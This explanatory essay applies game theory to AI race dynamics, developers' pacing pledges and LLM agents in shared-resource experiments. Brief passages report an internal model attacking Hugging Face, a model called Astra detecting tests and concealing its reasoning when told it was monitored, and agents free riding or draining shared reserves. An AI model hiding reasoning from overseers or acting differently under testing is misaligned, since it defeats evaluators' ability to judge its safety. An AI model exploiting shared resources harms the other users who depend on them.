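Exclusion also reduces the gain from free riding, and it can be cheaper to enforce than a fine. Suppose five herders agree to keep 12 animals each and ban anyone who cheats from the pasture for the following year. A herder who keeps 36 animals earns an extra 576 but loses the 720 he would have earned the next year, so he has reason to obey if he values next year's earnings at more than 0.8 of this year's. His neighbours have more grass while he is away. If they still keep 12 animals each, they each earn 864 instead of 720, so they gain by punishing him, which removes the second-order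 free-rider problem. But they would gain just as much by banning an innocent man, so the herders also need a fair way to settle disputes.

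## AI developers and the cost of restraint

AI companies do most of their work in private and cannot shut a rival down, whereas herders can count their neighbours' cattle and a village can keep a cheat off its pasture. If one company spends longer on safety tests, a competitor may release a better model first and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that no company therefore wants to slow down first, even if all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer.

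In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analysed this as a collective action problem. In their terms, a company cooperates by investing enough in safety, security and the study of social effects, and defects by investing less. Companies that cooperate in this way can still compete over everything else.

Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug very costly to sell. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI. Few buyers can judge whether a model is safe, even its developers find its failures hard to predict, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Their argument assumes that being first is an advantage, which isn't always true, since a company that comes second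 can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

The paper uses a payoff table for two companies. The first payoff in each cell is Company 1's.

| | Company 2 cooperates | Company 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 cooperates** | *a*₁, *a*₂ | *b*₁, *b*₂ |
| **Company 1 defects** | *c*₁, *c*₂ | *d*₁, *d*₂ |

For Company 1, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the payoffs *R*, *S*, *T* and *P*. For Company 2, *b* and *c* change places, since *b*₂ is what it gets by defecting alone. (One of the paper's footnotes swaps *b*₁ and *c*₁, but the table and the main text agree.)

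Let *p* be how likely Company 1 thinks it is that Company 2 will cooperate. Company 1 should cooperate if

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*,

which is the same as

*p* × greed + (1 − *p*) × fear < 0.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely.

| Factor | What changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* is higher | Greed counts for more and fear for less |
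| Shared upside | *R* is higher | Less greed |
| Low exposure | *S* is higher | Less fear |
| Low advantage | *T* is lower | Less greed |
| Shared downside | *P* is lower | Less fear |

A fine for skipping safety tests discourages free riding, because it reduces what a company gains by skipping them while its rivals don't. A company may also skip tests because it fears that rivals will exploit its restraint. That fear is weaker if customers will pay extra for a safer model, since the company then loses less by testing thoroughly while others cut corners.

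Trust is less helpful than the list suggests. With Ann and Ben's payoffs, greed is 2 and fear is 1, so a company that thinks its rival is 20% likely to cooperate expects to gain 1.2 by defecting, and one that thinks its rival is 80% likely to cooperate expects to gain 1.8. Askell and colleagues warn that trust can backfire in games like chicken, but it also backfires in any prisoner's dilemma where greed is larger than fear. More trust can lead a company to cooperate only if greed is already negative.

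A worse shared downside may not be enough either. If *P* falls from 1 to −1 and nothing else changes, fear falls to −1 but greed stays at 2, which puts the companies in a game of chicken.

### A race that only one team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race could erode caution. In the model, *n* teams race to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides who wins when *μ* is large, but skipping precautions matters more as *μ* shrinks.

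A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. In equilibrium they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se* to it. But if it would have won anyway, it now has a more dangerous AI, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The gain and the cost balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so

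*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

When two teams compete and enmity (*e*) and *μ* both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. Half of all races then end in disaster, and each team has a 25% chance of building an AI that works. If both took every precaution, each would have a 50% chance. They therefore have a collective action problem, even though each cares only about winning safely. If enmity falls to 0.5, both take every precaution.

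The next table gives the risk of disaster when *μ* is 2, using the formulas in the paper.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival does the same to stay ahead.

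Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, showed that Armstrong and colleagues' result about information depends on an extreme assumption, that a team with even a slightly higher score is certain to win. In their own model, a higher score only makes winning more likely. Cutting corners then gains a team less, and teams that find they are far apart have room to be careful. Unless small leads are very decisive, the race is often safer when every team knows everyone's capability than when each knows only its own.

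In another version of the race, the loser's AI can cause a disaster too. Safety then becomes partly a public good, and each team can free ride on the other's precautions. This version seems more realistic for companies that all release their models.

### When rivals can watch each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, but real companies can see some of what their rivals do and change course. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until they decide to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

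In one of their examples, each step forward raises the value of a firm's market by about 35%, and a firm that is one step ahead gets 73% of the sales. The risk starts at 0.2 a step and grows by about half with each further step. If the two firms could make a binding agreement, they would do best to stop after one step, when the chance that disaster had already struck would be 22%. Without an agreement, there is an equilibrium in which they both stop after three and a half steps, when that chance is 78%. Each firm can see immediately when the other stops, but a firm that stopped earlier would leave its rival free to pull ahead and take its customers.

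The problem is worse when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, or doubt that it ever will. If each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or never stop. Faster detection can even do harm in this case, because each firm would prefer to stop second and is more tempted to wait if it expects to learn quickly that the other has stopped.

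A second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Firms *race* if they go at top speed, and *pace* if they keep level with safety research.

Suppose *g* is one half. In each unit of time at top speed, a firm's progress raises its own profits by 2 and lowers its rival's by 1. The table shows what happens if the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research.

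| Risk of disaster per unit of time | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

The first cutoff, 0.5, is what each firm gains when both race. Their progress is faster by one half, and each unit of shared progress raises each firm's profits by 2 − 1 = 1. Below this cutoff, both firms would rather race together than pace together, so they have no collective action problem. But the model counts only the firms' own losses, and a risk too small to deter them could still be intolerable for everyone else.

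The second cutoff is 1, half of 2, which is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone. Above it, a leading firm does better to slow down for a while even if its rival is sure to keep racing. Between the two cutoffs, the better choice depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down briefly while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing immediately, but it does better to slow down if the rival will too.

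Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. If firms see only the models that others have released, and the discount rate is 3, pacing survives a delay of up to 0.61 units of time when the risk is 0.9, but only 0.20 when the risk is 0.7. These figures assume that unreleased systems are harmless, which now looks too optimistic because in 2026 an internal OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

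Knowing more about a rival makes a race more dangerous in some models and safer in others. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning how capable a rival is can add to the danger because it may show that the race is close. In Fudenberg and Koh's, learning whether a rival is holding back makes the race safer because each firm needs to know this before it can reward restraint.

People also respond to their rivals in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs. In each round, a player moved 1 step by developing safely or 1.5 steps by developing unsafely. The unsafe choice also earned more immediately, but it increased the player's own risk of a setback if he won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

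Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They chose unsafe development more often after their rival had done so and when they were falling behind. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment should check them. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody had to hold back for the good of the pair.

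### Do developers want mutual restraint?

Whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose two companies have the same payoffs as Ann and Ben, except that if either one races, the risk of a disaster lowers each company's expected payoff by *L*. The risk is no higher if both race.

| Expected cost *L* | *T*, *R*, *P*, *S* | Greed | Fear | Game |
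|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 4, 3, 0, −1 | 1 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 2, 3, −2, −3 | −1 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| 5 | 0, 3, −4, −5 | −3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

A large enough risk removes greed, because no company wants to win a race that is likely to ruin it. Fear remains, because a company that holds back alone still faces the same disaster and loses its customers as well. When *L* is 3, each company should hold back if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. When *L* is 5, that threshold falls to 25%.

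The companies may also disagree about the risk. If one thinks *L* is 1, racing is its dominant strategy. The other may think *L* is 5 and still race because it knows its rival will. In that case, better evidence about the danger could help more than promises.

Some leading developers talk as if they were in a stag hunt. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both in *Racing to Ruin*.

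These answers are weak evidence. A company in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, so it could honestly give the same answers and still race if the others stopped. Amodei also seems to want a slowdown rather than a halt. In November he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included everyone who matters.

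Others reject mutual restraint because they think it sacrifices too much or that the danger is exaggerated. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, take the danger seriously but point out that slower progress could delay new cures for diseases. They think the case for slowing down depends on whether companies are close to automating AI research, how risky that would be, and whether slowing down is a good way to deal with the risk. Someone who is skeptical on any of these points may not see a collective action problem.

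*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that developers gain by racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. According to the paper, supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is the dominant strategy. The paper replies that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, racing is not in a developer's own interest, and the developer needs better judgement more than guarantees from its rivals.

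Cooperation also depends on whether the race has an end. Askell and colleagues consider it speculative that one company will reach a finishing line and leave the rest behind. Developers may instead compete indefinitely, which lets them reward and punish each other's earlier choices. But a sudden leap could make the race more like a game played once. With Ann and Ben's payoffs, cooperation is a bad bet for a perfectly patient company that knows nothing about its rival and thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the current round is the last.

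So far the race looks like a repeated game, since American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. But AI is doing more of the work of building its successors, and METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company might reasonably worry that the next big lead will be permanent.

### Promises to slow down

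In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, and to help it instead. Rivals who believe this can be careful with less fear that OpenAI will overtake them at the last moment. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and outsiders cannot test the promise until a project comes close.

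In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The policy protects OpenAI from being the only careful company. Like tit for tat, it might also deter rivals from weakening their safeguards, because they would expect any advantage to be temporary. But OpenAI could mistake a rival's careful release for a careless one, and both might then lower their standards.

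In February 2026, Anthropic similarly dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. This spares it the risk of pausing while everyone else carries on. It also makes restraint by Anthropic less certain, so a rival that would have reciprocated has less reason to hold back. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept the commitments if it had left them in place.

By the middle of the year, Anthropic was calling for a conditional pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes its proposal for "a global coordination mechanism", loosely modelled on treaties that limited nuclear missiles. According to Fudan University, the proposal required leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective checks, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind and achieve much less.

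Like an assurance contract, this kind of pledge protects companies from holding back alone, but each would still gain by secretly carrying on. The pledge may also never take effect. If each of four rivals had an independent 80% chance of joining, all four would join only 41% of the time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, says that Anthropic will never have to keep the pledge because one of its rivals will always refuse.

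In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi stresses that the signatories wanted the tools to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

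The statement could change what companies believe about each other. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Any company that had doubted its rivals were worried now had some reason to think they were. The names are public, but signing is easy and commits no company to slow down, so a company that means to race could sign in the hope that others will slow down.

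In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also worried him. He proposed that each leading company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too.

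On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was putting off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and safety. He argued that this was a substantial delay when American rivals are only months apart. The delay doesn't reduce what those rivals would gain by racing, and may give them a chance to catch up. At most it could persuade them that Anthropic is willing to accept some disadvantage, which might make them more willing to do the same.

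The delay is a weak signal even of that. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a document for investors in October. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when training begins. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so the blogger believes that the schedule did change. But Anthropic chose the dates, and it will decide when it is safe to begin. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Index funds had to buy the shares at the same time, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it makes it harder to argue that they saw it as a serious sacrifice.

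The delay is also short. Tech Trenches compares it with the four months that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos earlier in the year, and notes that the company's latest products still came out on schedule. A delay by one company does not slow its rivals. These are serious objections to the delay as a way to buy time, but a small step could still be useful if it led other companies to take a larger one.

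Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research that makes future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading American developer wait 60 to 90 days. A legal requirement would reduce free riding more than a voluntary wait, because it would remove the advantage a company could gain by not waiting. A regulator would still have to find out when each company began using a model in its own research.

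Fear of exploitation fits these events fairly well. Companies have repeatedly made their restraint conditional on what rivals do, and they have taken only small steps alone. But a company that wanted to free-ride might behave the same way. To tell the two motives apart, we would have to see what each company did after its rivals credibly slowed down, and no such slowdown has happened yet.

### Checking on a rival

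A company's promise to pace its AI development is much more useful if rivals can find out whether the company is keeping it. Amodei's plan would give evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has already let METR's researchers review its internal data and interview its staff, which allowed METR to estimate how fast Anthropic was progressing.

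Such evaluators could tell a rival whether a company has postponed a training run, long before the company releases the finished model. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, they shorten the delay before anyone notices cheating. This can make a rival more confident that the company is complying, and reduce the gain from secretly racing. Evaluators are more useful if they report on compliance without revealing too much about capability, since news that a competitor is just ahead could speed up the race.

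Thezvi welcomes the evaluators but thinks companies are giving them less access than an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. The evaluators also depend on the companies for any access at all. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

Verifying that a company has slowed down may be easier than verifying that its models are safe. Rodriguez describes how OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that a new model, Astra, was very good at hacking. When outside testers examined Astra, it detected the testing about half the time. When told that its reasoning was being read, it wrote down much less of it. The testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

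Even the pace of AI development is hard to define. In *ChinaTalk's ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. A company could obey a limit on the size of its training runs and still advance quickly with better methods. The Törbel villagers could settle an argument by counting cows and looking in a barn, but AI developers would first have to agree on what to count.

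### When cooperation serves the companies

Companies can also cooperate against their customers. A price war hurts every firm in it but helps buyers, which is one reason antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors. An agreement to slow the release of better models might keep prices high and protect the leading companies from newcomers.

Suppose two AI companies would each gain 2 by agreeing to race less, while their customers would lose 6 because better products would arrive later. Together, the companies and their customers would be 2 worse off. The agreement would therefore benefit society only if it reduced the expected harm to people by more than 2. The companies would have the same incentive to agree even if it prevented no harm.

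People outside the companies may also need them to show more restraint than they would choose. A company worth $300 billion cannot lose more than that, whether its AI does $300 billion of damage or $3 trillion. It therefore has too little reason to prevent the worst disasters, and all its competitors may too. Even if the companies solved their own collective action problem, they could settle on a level of risk that suited their shareholders but was far too high for everyone else.

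Askell and colleagues distinguish cooperating on safety from agreeing not to compete. Companies that share research on safe design or adopt the same tests can still compete on price and quality. A joint limit on the rate of progress is harder to distinguish from an agreement not to compete, because companies compete largely on how fast they progress. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

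Government involvement can make self-regulation work better. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's inspection body with a voluntary programme in the chemical industry. The nuclear body has the better reputation, and this may be because the government regulator it has an agreement with can impose sanctions.

Critics suspect that the companies want government involvement for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy", an attempt to shape the rules to suit his own company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, however, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who has written about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he doubted Anthropic's call for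 a slowdown was genuine. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic published its November proposals eleven days after its shares began trading.

Anthropic's sincerity is hard to judge from outside, and it matters less than either side supposes. Mutual restraint is supposed to benefit the companies too, so Anthropic could gain from a rule that was also good for the public. The critics' suspicion is a good reason to examine what a rule would do. A requirement that only large companies can afford to meet would protect them from competition, while a waiting period that applied only to the most capable models would put more of the burden on the leading companies.

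### The United States and China

Countries face a similar problem, and no government above them can enforce an agreement. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Xi called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

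China's objection makes sense for a country that is behind. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 4 to the leader but only 2 to the follower, because it preserves the leader's advantage. If racing is worth 2.5 to each before counting any disaster, the follower prefers to race, so this is not a collective action problem. But if both expect a shared disaster to reduce the value of racing by 1, racing is worth only 1.5 to each and both prefer to slow down. An agreement could become possible if both governments saw racing as more dangerous, or if the leader offered the follower a larger share of the benefits.

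Many Americans who oppose slowing AI development fear that China would continue. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, even if China didn't slow down at all. Thezvi thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But a single company can't count on all of it, because another American company may be only a few weeks behind.

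A domestic rule could help with this. If all the leading American companies waited six weeks, none would lose ground to another, though they would all lose some of their lead over China. *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, suggests that domestic regulation of AIs above a certain capability level may be a good place to start. Such a rule would reduce each company's fear of its American rivals and could take effect before any agreement with China, but it could not safely last much longer than the American lead.

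In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the same group also proposes a joint pause by the United States and China. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the plan would stop the most advanced development for a couple of years and includes elaborate ways of catching cheats. Semafor's writer finds the plan reassuring about economic growth, since existing AI could still transform many industries, but thinks it requires world leaders to be implausibly wise.

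Amodei also supports bills meant to hold back China's AI industry. If the bills worked, American companies would have less to fear from slowing down. But Chinese leaders already suspect that talk of slowing down is a way to keep China behind, and such bills give them another reason to think so.

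## AI agents sharing a resource

An *AI agent* is a program, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again. Agents may compete for a resource without knowing anything about each other. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that many people's AI assistants use at once. If too many assistants send requests as fast as they can, everyone waits longer.

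Suppose ten assistants share such a service. An assistant that sends every request twice saves its user 3 seconds but makes all ten users wait 1 second longer, so its own user gains 2 seconds and the other nine lose 1 each. If all ten do this, each user waits 7 seconds longer than if none did. Yet each assistant has served its user as well as it could, so someone who tested it alone would find nothing wrong. Willis and colleagues report a similar case, in which programs collecting data to train language models sent so many requests to some small code-hosting sites that the sites went offline.

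An organisation that runs all the agents can give each a quota, much as the sole owner of a pasture limits his own herd. But when the agents belong to different organisations, failures can arise that no single organisation can control, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Organisations that share a platform can still agree on rules for it, but there is no central authority to impose rules on the open internet.

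### Early experiments

Researchers studied these problems before language models became common. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017) used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually comes to repeat those that earn the most reward. In one game, two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam at each other. An agent hit twice was out of the game for a while, which left all the apples to its rival. The agents learned to fire more often when apples grew back slowly, or when hits removed the rival for longer.

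The researchers then paired aggressive agents with peaceful ones and used their scores as *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* to classify the game by its greed and fear. Both were positive, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma. The same was true of a second game, in which two wolves hunted prey. Each agent treated the other as part of its surroundings and did not reason about it, so greed and fear here describe only the payoffs.

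In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues tested language models with a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five copies of a model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the agents can talk, and then the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. Each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish die out. In other versions, the agents share a pasture or a river.

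Most of the models never kept the resource going for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 8 of 15 runs. Several models used up the whole resource in the first month, so each agent got 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have had over the year.

Free riding doesn't explain these failures well. If the other four agents keep taking 10 tons each, every extra ton the fifth takes now leaves it two fewer to take next month. It does better to hold back until the last month, even if it cares only about its own catch. But an agent that expects the others to empty the lake has good reason to take what it can. The failures therefore suggest either fear or poor planning. Piatti and colleagues think poor planning is more likely, because most models seemed unable to work out the long-term effects of their actions.

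The models did much better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning. But the prompt, quoted in a replication by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), also told the agents the largest catch that would not shrink the stock, so some of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate that limit themselves.

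### A shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed an experiment in July 2026 that shows more clearly what selfish but far-sighted agents would have done. Four copies of a model each managed the electricity of one household. Each household had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day but needed 10 at night, so in each round it was 2.75 kWh short and the four together were 11 kWh short. They could draw on a shared reserve that held up to 60 kWh, started with 30, and renewed itself fastest when it was half full.

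In each round, an agent decided how much spare electricity to store in its own battery and how much to give to the reserve. It also decided how much to request from the reserve at night, and how much of its household's consumption to switch off, up to 3 kWh. If the reserve ran out, the household had to buy expensive electricity from the grid.

The researchers told each agent to keep its own household supplied throughout the run. They warned that draining the reserve could reduce its capacity for everyone, but did not ask the agents to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had given or taken, and they did not know that there would be 24 rounds.

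The researchers varied how fast the reserve renewed and ran each condition ten times with each model. The table shows the reserve's average shortfall from the level at which it renews fastest. The last two columns show the shortfall the researchers calculated for self-interested households that give the next round 0.90 or 0.95 of the weight they give the current one.

| Most the reserve can renew per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish, weight 0.90 | Selfish, weight 0.95 |
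|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% | 36% | 0% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% | 58% | 0% |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could renew at least the 11 kWh that the households needed. When it could not, they overdrew it, and it was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. At first, the households could have limited their withdrawals to what the reserve renewed if each had cut its use by less than half a kilowatt-hour. Instead they met their needs early on, then bought more than 93% of their grid electricity in the second half of the run.

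On Hardin's pasture, a herder gains by adding an animal whatever his neighbours do, and looking further ahead does not change that. In the energy experiment, by contrast, even a selfish household would have done better to hold back if it gave enough weight to later rounds and expected the others to do the same. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain why the reserve ran out, because the agents behaved as short-sighted, selfish players would.

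That describes what the agents did but doesn't explain why. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve renews, or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same result. So could fear that the others would use any electricity an agent saved, which would make saving it pointless.

The agents may also have expected a short run. If they thought each round had a 10% chance of being the last, that alone could explain a weight of 0.90. But the researchers also tested a reserve that renewed quickly and faced higher demand. Selfish households with a weight of 0.90 would have left that reserve 19% below its best level on average, while the models left it 63% to 72% below. This would be good planning only if the agents expected a very short run.

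When the researchers had the models reason for longer in the scarcest condition, Gemini's shortfall dropped from 46% to 10%, but the other two models did no better. The calculated benchmarks are limited to simple plans, in which a household always gives, requests and switches off the same fractions, and they assume that there is no last round.

### Free riding, instructions and habit

Some models free ride. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game with 20 tokens each. Each copy could join a group with sanctions or one without, as in the human experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach.

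Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average and almost always chose the group with sanctions. The model o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, contributed only 5.4. In one explanation, it wrote that the others had been giving about 10 tokens and that its best strategy was "to free-ride". Since it expected the others to contribute, it was free riding rather than protecting itself in case they gave nothing.

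Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning models often cooperate worse, but their results were mixed. With a medium amount of reasoning, the model o3-mini contributed 11 tokens on average and always more than 5. The researchers also ran two of the reasoning models only once because of the cost.

Newer models defect in one-shot games whether or not they reason first. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. Five of the six defected almost every time, and only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. But the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had deliberately set no goal. The models that defected were doing what they had been told, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave without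 that instruction.

A stag hunt tests fear better, since no player gains by exploiting a cooperator. Tewolde and colleagues included one, and both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 regularly failed to hunt the stag. They may have doubted their partners or misjudged the game. GPT-4o sometimes chose at random even after working out which choice was better, giving unpredictability as its reason.

Cooperation can be just as hard to interpret. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues had groups of six play a *collective-risk dilemma*. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends up below 120 units, there is a known risk that everyone loses whatever they have kept. If the group reaches the target, a player who contributed an equal share of 20 keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes,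 each player keeps, on average, 40 units multiplied by the chance of avoiding the loss. Sharing the contributions equally to reach the target therefore leaves players better off on average than contributing nothing only when the risk is above 50%.

Four of the five models paid about 20 at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when there was no risk and the money could do no good. Neither greed, fear nor concern for others can explain this. The models seem to have paid an equal share out of habit.

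Their habit depended partly on what the researchers told them. When the instructions said that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk but about 20 when the risk was just 10%. A very cautious player might also pay 20 to avoid a 10% risk of losing everything, so the payments at zero risk are clearer evidence of habit. When the researchers asked them separately, three of the models could usually tell which plan had the higher average payoff, but they kept contributing the same amounts.

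The same experiment also found free riding and poor planning. Grok 4.20 usually contributed far more than its share, and several models contributed less when they had more Grok partners. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when it played with five copies of Grok. Copies of Qwen3-235B contributed their shares for nine rounds, but nearly all contributed nothing in the last, so they almost never reached the target. Qwen stopped contributing just as often when its money was needed as when it wasn't. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but five copies with Qwen as the sixth player reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

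### What happens when users copy success

Even if some agents cooperate, their users may switch to agents that earn more. Willis and colleagues simulated this with 512 users. They asked three language models to write strategies for three games, half meant to serve the group and half selfish. The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into code, which let the researchers run thousands of games with little computation. After each set of games, every user compared results with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more.

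Users in groups of four ended up with 57% to 91% of the possible benefit, depending on the game. In groups of 64, they ended up with only 4% to 23%, and most were using selfish strategies. Imitation caused this decline, and a user who copies a higher earner does not have to be greedy or afraid, or even know that the new strategy is selfish.

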